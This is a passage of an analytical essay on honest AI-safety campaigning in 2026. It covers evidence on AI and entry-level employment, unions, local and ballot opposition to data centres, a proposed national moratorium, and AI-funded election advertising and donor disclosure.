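The most prominent evidence of harm comes from payroll records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed between 3.5 and 5 million US employees a month through June 2026. They ranked occupations by how far language models could take over their tasks. From November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew about 10% in the rest. For every 100 young workers they had at the start, the exposed occupations had 89 at the end. They would have had 110 if they had kept pace, so the gap is:

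1 − 89 ÷ 110 = 0.19, or 19%

The gap was 15% a year earlier. It comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and the records show no widespread job losses across the economy.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, it is larger in their sample than in national surveys, and some of the divergence between occupations began before ChatGPT. But it kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and the declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks.

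The main rival explanation is remote work. Managers find it harder to train a beginner they rarely meet, so they may prefer to hire someone experienced. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, examined 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. The occupations most exposed to AI are largely the ones people can do from home (the two rankings correlate at 0.77), so a study that measures only AI exposure may pick up the effect of remote work. High exposure to either one, analysed alone, predicted a fall in the share of new hires going to junior workers. When they analysed both together, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

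The timing also points to a cause other than AI. Junior workers' share of new hires in the four countries was already about five percentage points below its 2019 level when ChatGPT came out, according to *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*. A New York Fed analysis, *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (2026), attributes 64% of the recent rise in unemployment among young graduates to remote work.

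Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the gap they found persists when they control for remote work. They count young employees up to mid-2026, while Lambert and Schindler study the mix of new hires up to 2025 and say they have not ruled out strong effects of AI. The dispute matters to campaigners because it affects the remedy. If employers turn down graduates because nobody is in the office to train them, slowing AI development would not help those graduates.

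*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) used the US government's household survey to look for an effect on the class of 2026. Unemployment among recent graduates did not spike between June and August compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. The rate was 7.3% (Reporter.gr, *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη «σκοτώνει» θέσεις εργασίας για τους αποφοίτους πανεπιστημίων;*), while summer averages since 2022 have ranged from 6.3% to 7.8% (TechRadar, *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect*).

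Their result is compatible with the 19% gap. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a restaurant isn't counted as working in an exposed occupation, but she isn't unemployed either. The household survey is also much smaller than the payroll sample, so it might not detect a modest increase in unemployment.

### What a campaigner can claim

On this evidence, an honest leaflet could say, "Employers have cut back on hiring young people for jobs that AI can partly do. Economists disagree about how much of the cutback is due to AI." It could also mention losses in particular trades. For example, one study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that writers' monthly earnings on an online labour platform had fallen by 5.2% four months after ChatGPT's release.

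The number of young workers in the exposed occupations fell by 11%, and the rest of the 19% gap reflects growth elsewhere, so the leaflet could not say that AI has wiped out 19% of entry-level jobs. In a ZipRecruiter survey, 47% of recent graduates said AI had already affected hiring in their field, according to KERA News' *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). The leaflet should not treat their answers as proof, because an applicant who hears nothing back can't know why.

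Campaigners should put forecasts in separate sentences and name the forecaster. According to Jacobs, in *New research from Yale says that AI has not yet disrupted*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said in May 2025 that US unemployment could reach 10% to 20% within five years. Goldman Sachs estimated that AI could displace 6% to 7% of the workforce, probably temporarily. Low unemployment in 2026 does not refute Amodei's forecast, which runs to 2030. But the economist Daron Acemoglu notes that AI developers have strong incentives to present their technology as transformative, so a campaigner who quotes Amodei should mention that his company sells AI.

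If an advocate is worried about disempowerment, her argument rests on the forecasts. A shortage of entry-level jobs harms the people looking for them, but it does not reduce citizens' influence over the state. She could say, "We are less worried about the jobs lost so far than about what these companies are trying to build."

### Remedies

Most employment remedies leave AI developers free to build whatever they like.

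| Measure | What it offers workers | Effect on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Help in moving to another occupation | None |
| Layoff reporting | Better evidence of which jobs AI replaces | Some early warning |
| Tax on automation | Slower replacement, or money for those replaced | Small, unless it reduces investment in AI |
| Ban on AI-only firing decisions | A person who must make the decision | Very small |
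| Limits on the pace of development | More time before AI can do their jobs | Delays more dangerous systems |

California's September 2026 ban on firing decisions made by AI alone could protect a worker from being fired because of an algorithm's mistake. It does not stop an employer from replacing a whole department with AI, as long as a manager makes the decision.

A tax on automation would help more people, but Kulveit and colleagues' reasoning implies that if it raised a great deal of money, the government would come to depend on AI profits instead of its citizens' work. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) maps a similar path from lost work to lost autonomy and suggests managing much of the risk downstream, partly by ensuring that people's needs are met. Kulveit and colleagues warn that state redistribution feeds people but also gives the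 state economic leverage over them.

Limits on the pace of AI development are the clearest example of a measure that addresses both job loss and catastrophe, though even they don't protect every job. If a law stopped companies from training more powerful models, employers could still replace workers with existing ones. A rule requiring a human driver in every lorry would protect drivers' jobs but wouldn't stop developers from building a system they could not control. An advocate who tells workers that a pause would save their jobs therefore has to specify which jobs.

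### What voters ask for

Voters want governments to act on AI, but it is less clear that they want AI slowed down. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Among participants who saw no political message, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and 64% wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation.

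Other participants read a statement from an invented politician. A pessimistic statement, which predicted fewer jobs and promised to protect workers, raised demand for intervention by 6.7 percentage points. It did not make people significantly more willing to sign a petition, and optimistic and balanced statements made them slightly less willing. When the researchers questioned some of the participants again a couple of months later, the differences in policy preferences had disappeared.

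About 43% of all participants said they would sign one of three petitions, and about 3% did. Of those who signed, 52% chose the petition that combined promoting AI with protecting workers, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one. This gives little support to a campaign to stop AI, although the survey is now old. Participants could also choose among nine policies, including a tax on firms that use robots, a universal income, training and stronger regulation of AI. None was a pause or a limit on how powerful AI could become, so the survey can't show how many people would have wanted either.

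Battiston and colleagues also cite an experiment by Anelli and colleagues, who showed workers videos of language models doing the main tasks of their occupations. The videos affected support for restrictive policies, such as an automation tax and AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution, which suggests that people don't treat restricting the technology and compensating workers as interchangeable.

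### The dispute over jobs as a way in

Messages about jobs came first in the American ranking, and some organisers want to build a movement on them. Alex McCoy, a left-wing organiser for the advocacy group Humans First, expects the protests that matter to be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. He calls these "symptoms" of a few investors and executives gathering unchecked power. He says in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* that people feel such harms now, which "doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet", the hostile AI of the *Terminator* films. John Sherman, who runs a non-profit that warns the public about extinction, says his "primary concern is x-risk" but that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination".

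Sherman told a journalist his motive, so it would be unfair to accuse him of hiding it. But a laid-off translator might object to her job loss being used as a way to raise concern about catastrophe. McCoy's version treats her more fairly, because it traces her job loss and the fear of catastrophe to the same cause and makes her complaint part of the argument.

Leicht, the critic of narrow child-safety laws, fears that a movement that takes on every concern about AI would drop extinction from its demands. McCoy replies that Congress will legislate on AI anyway and that organised groups will shape the result, so a safety movement that stays out of politics will have no influence on it. Both could be right, because a group that joins a coalition can be heard and still not get the provision it wants into the bill.

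A reader who commented on the article in Transformer accepted that AI had damaged the job market but called unemployment a governance problem, not a safety problem, and said that job displacement does not lead to loss of control. This is a fair objection to presenting layoffs as the first stage of a sudden takeover. It does not apply to the scenario described by Kulveit and colleagues, in which people lose control because they lose their work, even if no AI system disobeys.

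### Unions and the offer of compensation

Unions rarely aim to prevent human extinction. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America won a rule that studios can't require writers to use AI, and SAG-AFTRA won requirements for consent and payment when studios make digital replicas of actors. Both agreements restrict employers but not AI developers.

The International Longshoremen's Association, the dockworkers' union on the US East and Gulf coasts, has resisted automation itself. It went on strike in October 2024 over pay and automation, and returned to work after three days when employers offered a 62% raise over six years. It kept bargaining over automation and reached an agreement the following January. The union could do this after accepting the raise because employers still needed dockworkers. Workers whom AI had already replaced would lack that leverage, which is a reason to seek restraint early.

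An alliance between unions and safety advocates could break if a government offered displaced workers, for example, three years' income in return for the unions no longer demanding limits on AI development. Union leaders would have good reason to accept, because their duty is to their members, but the advocates would gain nothing. The advocates could not fairly call this a betrayal if they had recruited those members by talking only about pay.

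The advocates could still argue that the deal is bad for workers. The payments would last only as long as the government chose to continue them, and people who can't strike have little power to defend their payments. Another commenter on Transformer's article thinks the idea of living permanently on a basic income, with no way to get ahead through work, horrifies the populist right in particular. Some workers might therefore refuse the offer without any prompting. A pause comes too late for people who have already lost their jobs, so the advocates would be more convincing if they had supported compensation from the start, even though it does nothing about loss of control.

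## Data centres

AI companies train and run their models in data centres, which are warehouses of computers. Building one requires land, permits and a grid connection. A town can refuse to supply these, which gives its residents leverage that workers already replaced by AI lack.

Many American towns refused data centres in 2025 and 2026. Some people who fear an AI catastrophe support these towns, hoping that fewer data centres will mean less computing power for training dangerous models. Environmental harms also topped Social Change Lab's index of willingness to act. But an advocate may think some of her neighbours' claims are wrong, and telling them her motive doesn't solve that problem of honesty.

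### What residents object to

Electricity bills were a central complaint in Ohio, which had more data-centre measures on the ballot than any other state. Residents said they were already making hard choices about money and feared what they would have to cut next, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). They also complained about noise, pollution, water use and officials' secrecy. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) traces much of the national movement to Memphis, Tennessee, where Black-led groups challenged pollution from Elon Musk's xAI facility and the lack of public oversight. A company could address most of these complaints about its buildings without changing its models.

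Opposition has grown quickly. In an August 2026 poll by Heatmap and Embold Research, 75% of Americans said they would oppose a data centre near their home. A year earlier they were roughly split, according to Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026).

### How many projects opponents stopped

Estimates differ because organisations count different things. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counts projects that local opposition blocked or delayed. Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) counts only cancellations. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) reports figures from the firm Relae, which also counts only cancellations. PYMNTS's *Community Resistance Emerges as Major Obstacle to US Data Center Expansion* (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion*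 (2026) report Data Center Watch's figures for other periods.

| Count | Period | What it includes | Projects | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | All of 2025 | Blocked or delayed | Not given | $156 billion |
| Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April–June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Heatmap | January–September 2026 | Cancelled | Not given | $260 billion |
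| Heatmap | July–September 2026 | Cancelled | Not given | $130 billion |
| Relae | July–September 2026 | Cancelled | 16 | $64 billion |

The two $130 billion figures refer to different quarters and different outcomes. Adding Data Center Watch's quarterly figures could also count a project twice if opponents delayed it in both quarters.

Heatmap's total for July to September is about twice Relae's, although both count cancellations. Heatmap thinks even its figure is too low, because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment. But the figure could overstate the computing power lost, because a developer who intends to build one data centre may propose it to three towns and withdraw from two. Of the 16 projects Relae counted, local governments formally denied seven, zoning bans stopped four and developers withdrew five.

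### The November 2026 ballot measures

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states voted on 41 local measures on data centres, and 40 went against the industry. Gage reports this figure, as does National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), which uses complete results. Other trackers include different measures. Rosebud Consulting counted 44 approved restrictions, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). Ballotpedia's tally for all of 2026, cited in Chen's *Election results 2026* (2026), shows that voters favoured limits in 46 of 47 decided measures. In each count, the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, where voters rejected an extra review for some industrial projects.

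The margins were large, with 87% voting for restrictions in Perry, Ohio. But many measures are milder than a ban. Several apply only to data centres above 25 megawatts, or only for a limited period such as 180 days, and state law often protects projects that already have approval. One Kansas measure bans only facilities that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only for ten years, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). WVXU expects Ohio projects with permits to go ahead largely as planned.

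State governments have been more divided. Texas and New York have moratoriums. Maine's legislature voted to pause construction until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill, according to MultiState.

### Whether fewer buildings mean safer AI

A severe shortage of data centres could delay the next generation of models. Local opposition would cause such a shortage only if companies couldn't build elsewhere. A company turned away by one Ohio town can apply to another, or build abroad. The US government has let G42 and Humain buy Blackwell chips, which could train a dangerous model in the Gulf as easily as in Ohio.

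So far the lost capacity looks modest. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* says that more than 300 local bans have delayed only three developments, totalling 2.3 gigawatts, while companies expect 38 gigawatts to come online by 2027. These figures are second-hand and seem low beside $260 billion in cancellations, perhaps because bans cause only some cancellations. At face value, the delayed share is 2.3 ÷ 38, or about 6%. If capacity doubled every year, having 6% less of it than planned would set the industry back by:

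log₂(1 ÷ 0.94) = 0.09 years, or about a month

Even that month might not delay training. Companies use the same chips to train models and to run them for customers, so a company short of capacity could raise its prices, serve fewer customers and still finish its training run on time. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are looking for small sites of 20 to 30 megawatts, some of which would fall below the 25-megawatt limit that many towns chose. National Law Review predicts that the new limits will make existing capacity more valuable, so companies that already have approved sites may even gain.

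About $1 trillion of planned investment faces local opposition, and Heatmap finds that about half of the projects that met opposition this year were cancelled. If that continued and companies ran out of willing towns, the delay could last much longer than a month. Even then, a town's refusal wouldn't limit what a model may do. A zoning rule can cap a building's noise or power demand, but it doesn't require the company to test a model for hacking skill or report an escape. An audit law could apply wherever the company trained the model.

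### Sanders's national moratorium

A national moratorium would stop companies from simply moving to the next county. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont was probably the first member of Congress to propose one, in December 2025. He cited jobs and children's development, according to E&E News' *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium*. In a February statement, *Yes. We Need a Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, he agreed with local officials' concerns about land, water and electricity, but said there were also concerns beyond the environment.

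In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to pause AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity", according to a release from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. The first finding in the bill's draft text, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), cites warnings of catastrophic consequences from AI. Sanders called AI "literally an existential threat", according to NOTUS's *Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez Want to Halt Data Center Production*. A Senate speech published by GovInfo closely matches his wording elsewhere and warns that humans "could actually lose control over the planet".

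Sanders therefore passes the disclosure test easily. Anyone who supports his bill because of electricity prices can read about his fear of catastrophe at the start of the bill.

The moratorium would work mainly as leverage to get other laws passed. Reason's *AI Relies on Data Centers* (2026), which opposes the bill, lists what Congress would have to enact before construction could resume. The list includes federal review of AI products before release, a transferable measure. It also includes preventing job displacement, keeping consumers' electricity bills from rising, letting communities reject projects and sharing AI companies' wealth with the public. If Congress agreed on federal review but not on sharing wealth, it would have to keep the moratorium or repeal it, and repeal would be easier than passing the rest of the list.

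The bill would also restrict exports of AI chips to countries without similar safeguards, according to IBTimes UK's *Bernie Sanders, AOC Push for Pausing Data Centres to Regulate AI Progress* (2026). That would make it harder for companies to move abroad, but it would not stop China from building data centres with its own chips. The Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium* (2026) reports that Senator John Fetterman, a Democrat, refused to "help hand the lead in AI to China". Sanders's office points out that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have favoured slowing down. Both made this conditional on other countries doing the same, and the moratorium would not wait for them.

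Most lawmakers in both parties had rejected a moratorium by March, but the November votes renewed interest in it. Josh Hawley, the Republican behind the GUARD Act, called for one the following week, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). In February he and Richard Blumenthal had introduced the GRID Act, which would make data centres supply their own power so that they don't raise other customers' bills. That might satisfy someone who opposes data centres because of her electricity bill, but it would not satisfy Sanders, because AI development would continue as before. Many companies already build gas plants on site, so the Act could also increase local air pollution.

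### The evidence on water and electricity

One of the most familiar arguments against data centres is that AI uses a great deal of water, but at national scale it is also one of the weakest. Andy Masley argues in *The AI water issue is fake* (2025) that reports quote huge numbers of gallons without comparing them with what farms, factories and households use. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimates that US data centres directly used about 17 billion gallons of water in 2023. The US Geological Survey estimates that the country withdraws about 280 billion gallons of fresh water a day, so a year of cooling used about as much as the country withdraws in an hour and a half. Generating the data centres' electricity used much more water, about 211 billion gallons, but the total was still less than one day's withdrawals.

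These estimates predate much of the AI building boom. Tom's Hardware cites a projection that AI could use up to 600 billion gallons of water by 2030. It also repeats industry assurances, such as Sam Altman's claim that 38,000 ChatGPT queries use as much water as growing one almond. Altman has an interest in making the figure look small, and a town can't work out from a per-query figure how much water one data centre will take from its supply.

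The better reply to Masley is that water shortages are local, so a low national average doesn't rule them out. Tom's Hardware describes a data-centre project that used 29 million gallons over 15 months before low water pressure alerted its neighbours. That is about 64,000 gallons a day, or roughly what 200 American households use. This is well below the limit in the Kansas measure, so the harm depended as much on the local supply and the secrecy as on the amount.

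Electricity demand is a stronger argument than water use. The Berkeley laboratory estimated that data centres used 4.4% of US electricity in 2023, far more than their share of water. A typical AI data centre uses as much electricity as 100,000 households, according to the Los Angeles Times.

A data centre's demand can raise or lower its neighbours' bills, depending on how much new equipment the utility needs and who pays for it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a utility has $900 million in fixed costs and sells 9 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so it must recover 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data centre then buys another 3 billion. If serving it adds $150 million in costs and all customers share the total equally per kilowatt-hour, the charge falls to 8.75 cents. If serving it adds $600 million, the charge rises to 12.5 cents.

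Reports differ on whether data centres raise or lower other customers' bills. Tom's Hardware says that a data centre in Virginia led to a 76% rise in residents' bills, after which the state required data-centre companies to pay for transmission lines built only for them. The utility Entergy claims that Meta's payments for power in Louisiana will save its other customers $20 billion over 20 years. Both figures are second-hand, and Entergy wants the deal. IBTimes UK cites an analysis in which power costs rose by 267% over five years in some areas. Before repeating that figure, a campaigner should check whether it refers to wholesale prices or household bills, because wholesale power is only part of a bill.

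### What to say at a town meeting

An advocate who thinks the water argument is weak and the electricity argument depends on the contract could still speak honestly at a town meeting:

"I mostly worry about AI that people can't control, and stopping this one building won't do much about that. I'd like Congress to require safety tests. But I pay an electricity bill here too. Before we vote, the company should promise in writing to pay for its own power lines, and tell us how much water it will use on the hottest day of the year."

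In her speech, she discloses her motive, makes no claim she doubts, and asks for facts that would settle the local question. The speech is also less rousing than saying the data centre will drain the town's wells.

Suppose the next speaker does say that, and the advocate knows from the permit application that the data centre would barely use the wells. If she is one of 200 people in the hall, nobody can tell what she thinks from her silence. If the organisers have introduced her as their AI expert, the audience will probably take her silence as agreement. By Saul's definitions, she deliberately misleads them only if she intends this, but she is letting them rely on her for something she knows is false. If she nods, or prints the claim on the group's next leaflet, she is making the claim herself.

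The disclosure test would miss this problem, as it missed the exaggerated leaflet about suicides, but her neighbours could lose money by believing the claim. In Loudoun County, Virginia, tax revenue from data centres helped fund a cut in the tax on residents' cars, according to an analyst quoted in Reason. A town that turns down similar revenue to save wells that were never in danger loses the money without making its wells any safer.

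She could avoid embarrassing the speaker by showing him the permit before the meeting, or by saying from the floor that she reads the water figures differently and is more concerned about who pays for the power line. She should also allow for being wrong, since he may know more about how the wells behave in a dry summer.

The correction might lose the campaign some votes, and perhaps the whole vote. That would set back her main aim only slightly, because one data centre is a tiny part of the computing power AI companies are building, and the company could probably build it elsewhere.

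## Advertising and funding in the 2026 US elections

In the 2026 elections, groups that fear an AI catastrophe and investors who want light regulation both paid for advertisements about other concerns. Voters can't question a television advertisement as they can a speaker at a town meeting, so each side could mislead them about what it wanted or who was paying.

### The advertisements and their sponsors' aims

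The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, funded the $8 million campaign Protect What's Human. Combs describes two of its advertisements in *'Protect what's human'*. In one, a narrator asks whether the next generation will grow up with "the friends and mentors, teachers and coaches" who shaped earlier ones, and says that machines cannot raise children. The other begins from the idea that "our hands built America" and ends with the text "Protect what's human, regulate AI." Megan Garcia, whose son died after months of conversations with a chatbot, endorsed the campaign. The institute had already called for a ban on developing superintelligence, but the lines Combs quotes do not mention it.

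Most of the other groups advertised for or against candidates through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on federal races. Leading the Future, the industry-backed network, wants one national AI law that overrides state laws. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* reports that the network copied the cryptocurrency industry's 2024 strategy of talking about whatever would resonate with voters, "even if that means not mentioning AI at all". The network's advertisements praised Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, as a "MAGA warrior" who would lower "everyday costs". An earlier advertisement's closest reference to AI was "promoting American technology investment", according to Gold (2025), in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*.

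In New York, Leading the Future attacked Alex Bores, a congressional candidate and co-author of the state's AI safety law. It urged Democrats to "Reject Bores' hypocrisy on ICE" because he had worked for Palantir, a technology company with contracts from the immigration agency.

The rival network, Public First, wants stricter rules and gets much of its money from Anthropic. It ran advertisements for Donalds, a candidate for governor of Florida, that cited his apparent opposition to federal preemption of state AI laws, according to Arizona Capitol Times (2026). Two smaller groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, mainly tried to defeat candidates close to the AI industry. Guardrails Alliance said its goal was "to make AI money politically toxic", Gage reports. Riccardi reports in *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda before 2028* that Tomorrow Together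 pushed for new limits on AI and data centres.

The table codes the lines and themes in these news reports, so a full advertisement could contain more.

| Sponsor | Line or theme | Harm named | AI policy asked for | Catastrophe mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | "Protect what's human, regulate AI" | Loss of human relationships, creativity and independent thought | Regulation of an unspecified kind | No |
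| Public First | Donalds's opposition to preemption | None | Keep state AI laws | No |
| Guardrails Alliance | "Make AI money politically toxic" (its stated goal) | Industry influence | Stronger rules | No |
| Tomorrow Together | Limits on AI and data centres (its campaign theme) | None specified | New limits | No |
| Leading the Future, for Gober | "Lowering everyday costs" | Cost of living | None | No |
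| Leading the Future, against Bores | "Reject Bores' hypocrisy on ICE" | Immigration enforcement | None | No |

In its advertisements, the Future of Life Institute asks for less than it wants, but in the same direction. A viewer who learned about the ban it proposes might think the ban went too far, but would hardly be surprised that the institute favoured strict rules. The campaign therefore probably passes the onion test. Its weakness is that "regulate AI" is a vague demand, which a senator could satisfy with an age limit on companion chatbots.

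The gap is wider in Leading the Future's case. Texans who voted for Gober to bring down prices were also choosing how their representative would vote on preemption. His website listed "ensuring America's AI dominance" among his priorities, but the advertisements gave voters little reason to look there. Craig Murphy, a Republican consultant in Texas, told the Los Angeles Times that the group was "trying to be helpful in a campaign" instead of always discussing its own issue.

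The attack on Bores is harder to defend. He called the claims false and said he left Palantir because of its work for the immigration agency. Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded Palantir and has supported the immigration crackdown, has donated to Leading the Future. By Schwartzman's standard, a sponsor who sees nothing wrong with Palantir's contracts cannot sincerely offer them as a reason to reject Bores.

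AI money on both sides of the debate over stricter rules paid for bland praise of candidates. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) quotes two advertisements from the rival networks' committees. One praised Val Hoyle, an Oregon Democrat, for "standing up to big pharma". The other quoted President Trump's promise that Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, "will never let you down". A viewer could not tell from either line that AI money had paid for it, or which side the money came from. Common Dreams, a progressive outlet, quotes the journalist Ryan Cooper's charge that such committees "run pretextual ads" because the public dislikes what they really want. But the committees that wanted stricter rules ran bland advertisements too, even though popular opinion was on their side.

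Americans for Responsible Innovation, a safety group connected to Public First, ran advertisements against Representative Lori Trahan over her draft bill, which paired preemption with audits. According to *The Flood*, by Anton Leicht, the critic of narrow child-safety laws, the advertisements linked preemption to murders and school shootings, and one ended with images of a candlelight vigil for dead children. Leicht, who liked the draft, says the campaign did not mention its merits for safety. The group may have sincerely thought that the audits did not justify losing state laws, but viewers who might have wanted the audits could not weigh them against that loss without knowing about them.

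### Spending and results

Spending totals differ because organisations count different things. Gage reports from federal election filings that AI-focused super PACs spent $72.3 million. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives another tracker's figure of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives still higher amounts, and Public First supplied its own number.

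| Group | Reported spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public First | More than $63 million | 10 of 17 candidates elected |
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | 41 of 48 candidates elected, with two races uncalled |
| Tomorrow Together | $6.5 million | All 6 targets lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | $1.2 million announced in October | All 5 targets lost |

Riccardi gives the spending figure for Tomorrow Together, and *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026) gives the figure for Guardrails Alliance. Gage reports what happened to both groups' targets.

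*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the two large networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing one candidate, Bores. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent about $8 million opposing him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. On election night, Lasher told the two AI companies that he would not take his cues from either of them on "protecting our kids, our jobs, our environment" (Fortune, 2026). Leading the Future may have helped elect someone worse for its donors. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser about to join OpenAI, suggested that it might have done better to support Bores, because Lasher favours a moratorium on data centres, according to a news article on the website of the advocacy group Encode.

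### Why the results do not show that the advertisements worked

A committee can raise its success rate by supporting candidates who would have won anyway. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, shows this with Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's network. By her count, Fairshake won 84 of 92 races (91%), including all 74 in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones (56%). Leading the Future's 41 wins also included many safe seats. Gage finds that it lost all three competitive general-election races it entered, including a Senate race in South Carolina, where the Democrat called her opponent "Data Center Darline".

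The safety groups' wins have a different weakness as evidence that advertising worked, because Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. The Democrats that Public First supported won and most of the Republicans it supported lost, as one would expect if party mattered more than advertising. In Florida's 25th District, Public First supported the Republican, who lost to a Democrat whom Leading the Future had supported in his primary.

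Gage's tally of 11 defeats out of 11 for Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together counts Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice, because both groups opposed him. Nine of the ten people they targeted were Republicans, whose defeats might be explained by a swing towards Democrats. That can't explain the defeat of Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat who lost to the democratic socialist Angela Gonzales-Torres. Guardrails Alliance may have helped her, but so may her other positions, and one race isn't enough to separate the two effects.

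The message also spread far beyond the safety groups. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) cites a count of more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races in which Democrats aired advertisements against technology companies or data centres. Even if AI did shift votes, that would therefore not show that the safety groups caused the shift. To measure the effect of its own advertisements, a committee could pair similar television markets, air the advertisements in one randomly chosen market from each pair, and compare the votes.

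It is also unclear how much AI mattered to voters. In NBC's exit poll, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Gage, citing Politico's post-election analysis. But the subject ranked 19th among issues in a New York Times/Siena survey, according to The Blaze's *Don’t be fooled by Bernie Sanders* (2026), a partisan article that relies on the head of a technology trade group. Both results can be right, because voters can worry about AI without ranking it among their top issues. The 56% could also include voters who were worried about their electricity bills.

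### Honesty about the messenger

Leading the Future's super PAC has named its main donors in public filings, including the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, but it often hid its purpose in its advertisements. Public First was more open about wanting AI regulation but disclosed less about who funded its campaign.

Anthropic announced a $20 million pledge to Public First in February 2026 and later gave more. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reported that Public First's non-profit, Public First Action, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. The Los Angeles Times reported in June that millions more had come from undisclosed donors.

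Anthropic stipulated that its money could not be used on elections, Sledge reports. This limits what its gift can buy directly, but if Anthropic pays for a non-profit's policy work, the non-profit can spend other donations on candidates. In one reporting period, Public First Action passed nearly $10 million to a super PAC that supported Bores, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). If the restriction held, that money came from other donors, and the super PAC's filings would not identify them because they would name only the non-profit.

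Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who co-founded Public First, defends its spending as a response to the industry's. He called Leading the Future "the forcing function" in the Los Angeles Times and cited polls in which more than 80% of Americans wanted rules on AI safety. Those are reasons to raise money, but not to hide its source from voters. Anthropic's interest is also relevant, because it sells AI, and both it and its competitors would have to follow the rules it is paying to promote.

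The super PACs' names give voters little idea of who is behind them. Public First has Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats and Defending Our Values PAC for Republicans, while Leading the Future has Think Big and American Mission. It was easier to tell who was behind Protect What's Human, because the Future of Life Institute was publicly known as its funder.

### The charge of manufactured support

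Opponents also accuse safety groups of *astroturfing*, which means organising and paying for a campaign made to look like a spontaneous citizens' movement. The Dossier's article on Utah's HB 286 made a version of this accusation. Humans First, the group Alex McCoy organises for, could be suspected of the same thing. Hostile articles show that people make the accusation, but they are not evidence that it is true.

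A group can take outside money and still have genuine supporters. The parents who testified in Utah had real complaints, regardless of who funded the organisations alongside them. It would be fair to call a group's support fake if the group invented members, paid people to pose as volunteers, or hid a funder who made its decisions. Combs reports that the Future of Life Institute calls its campaign "pro-human" in response to a related suspicion that the campaign is against technology.

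Leicht argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that astroturfing can make politicians take public pressure less seriously. A politician who receives 5,000 calls cares about them mainly as a sign that many other people feel the same way. If she learns that a well-funded group recruited the callers, she has less reason to believe this, and she may start to doubt calls that nobody arranged. He thinks the Senate's 2025 vote to keep state AI laws owed much to opposition that looked genuine. Supporters of movement-building have replied that votes count regardless of who motivated them.

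The election weakened his objection, because the local votes against data centres mean politicians no longer have to infer public opinion from telephone calls. But those votes only measured opposition to the data centres themselves, so a politician could still suspect that demand for tests of powerful models comes mostly from a few donors.

### Whether the founders could steer a movement

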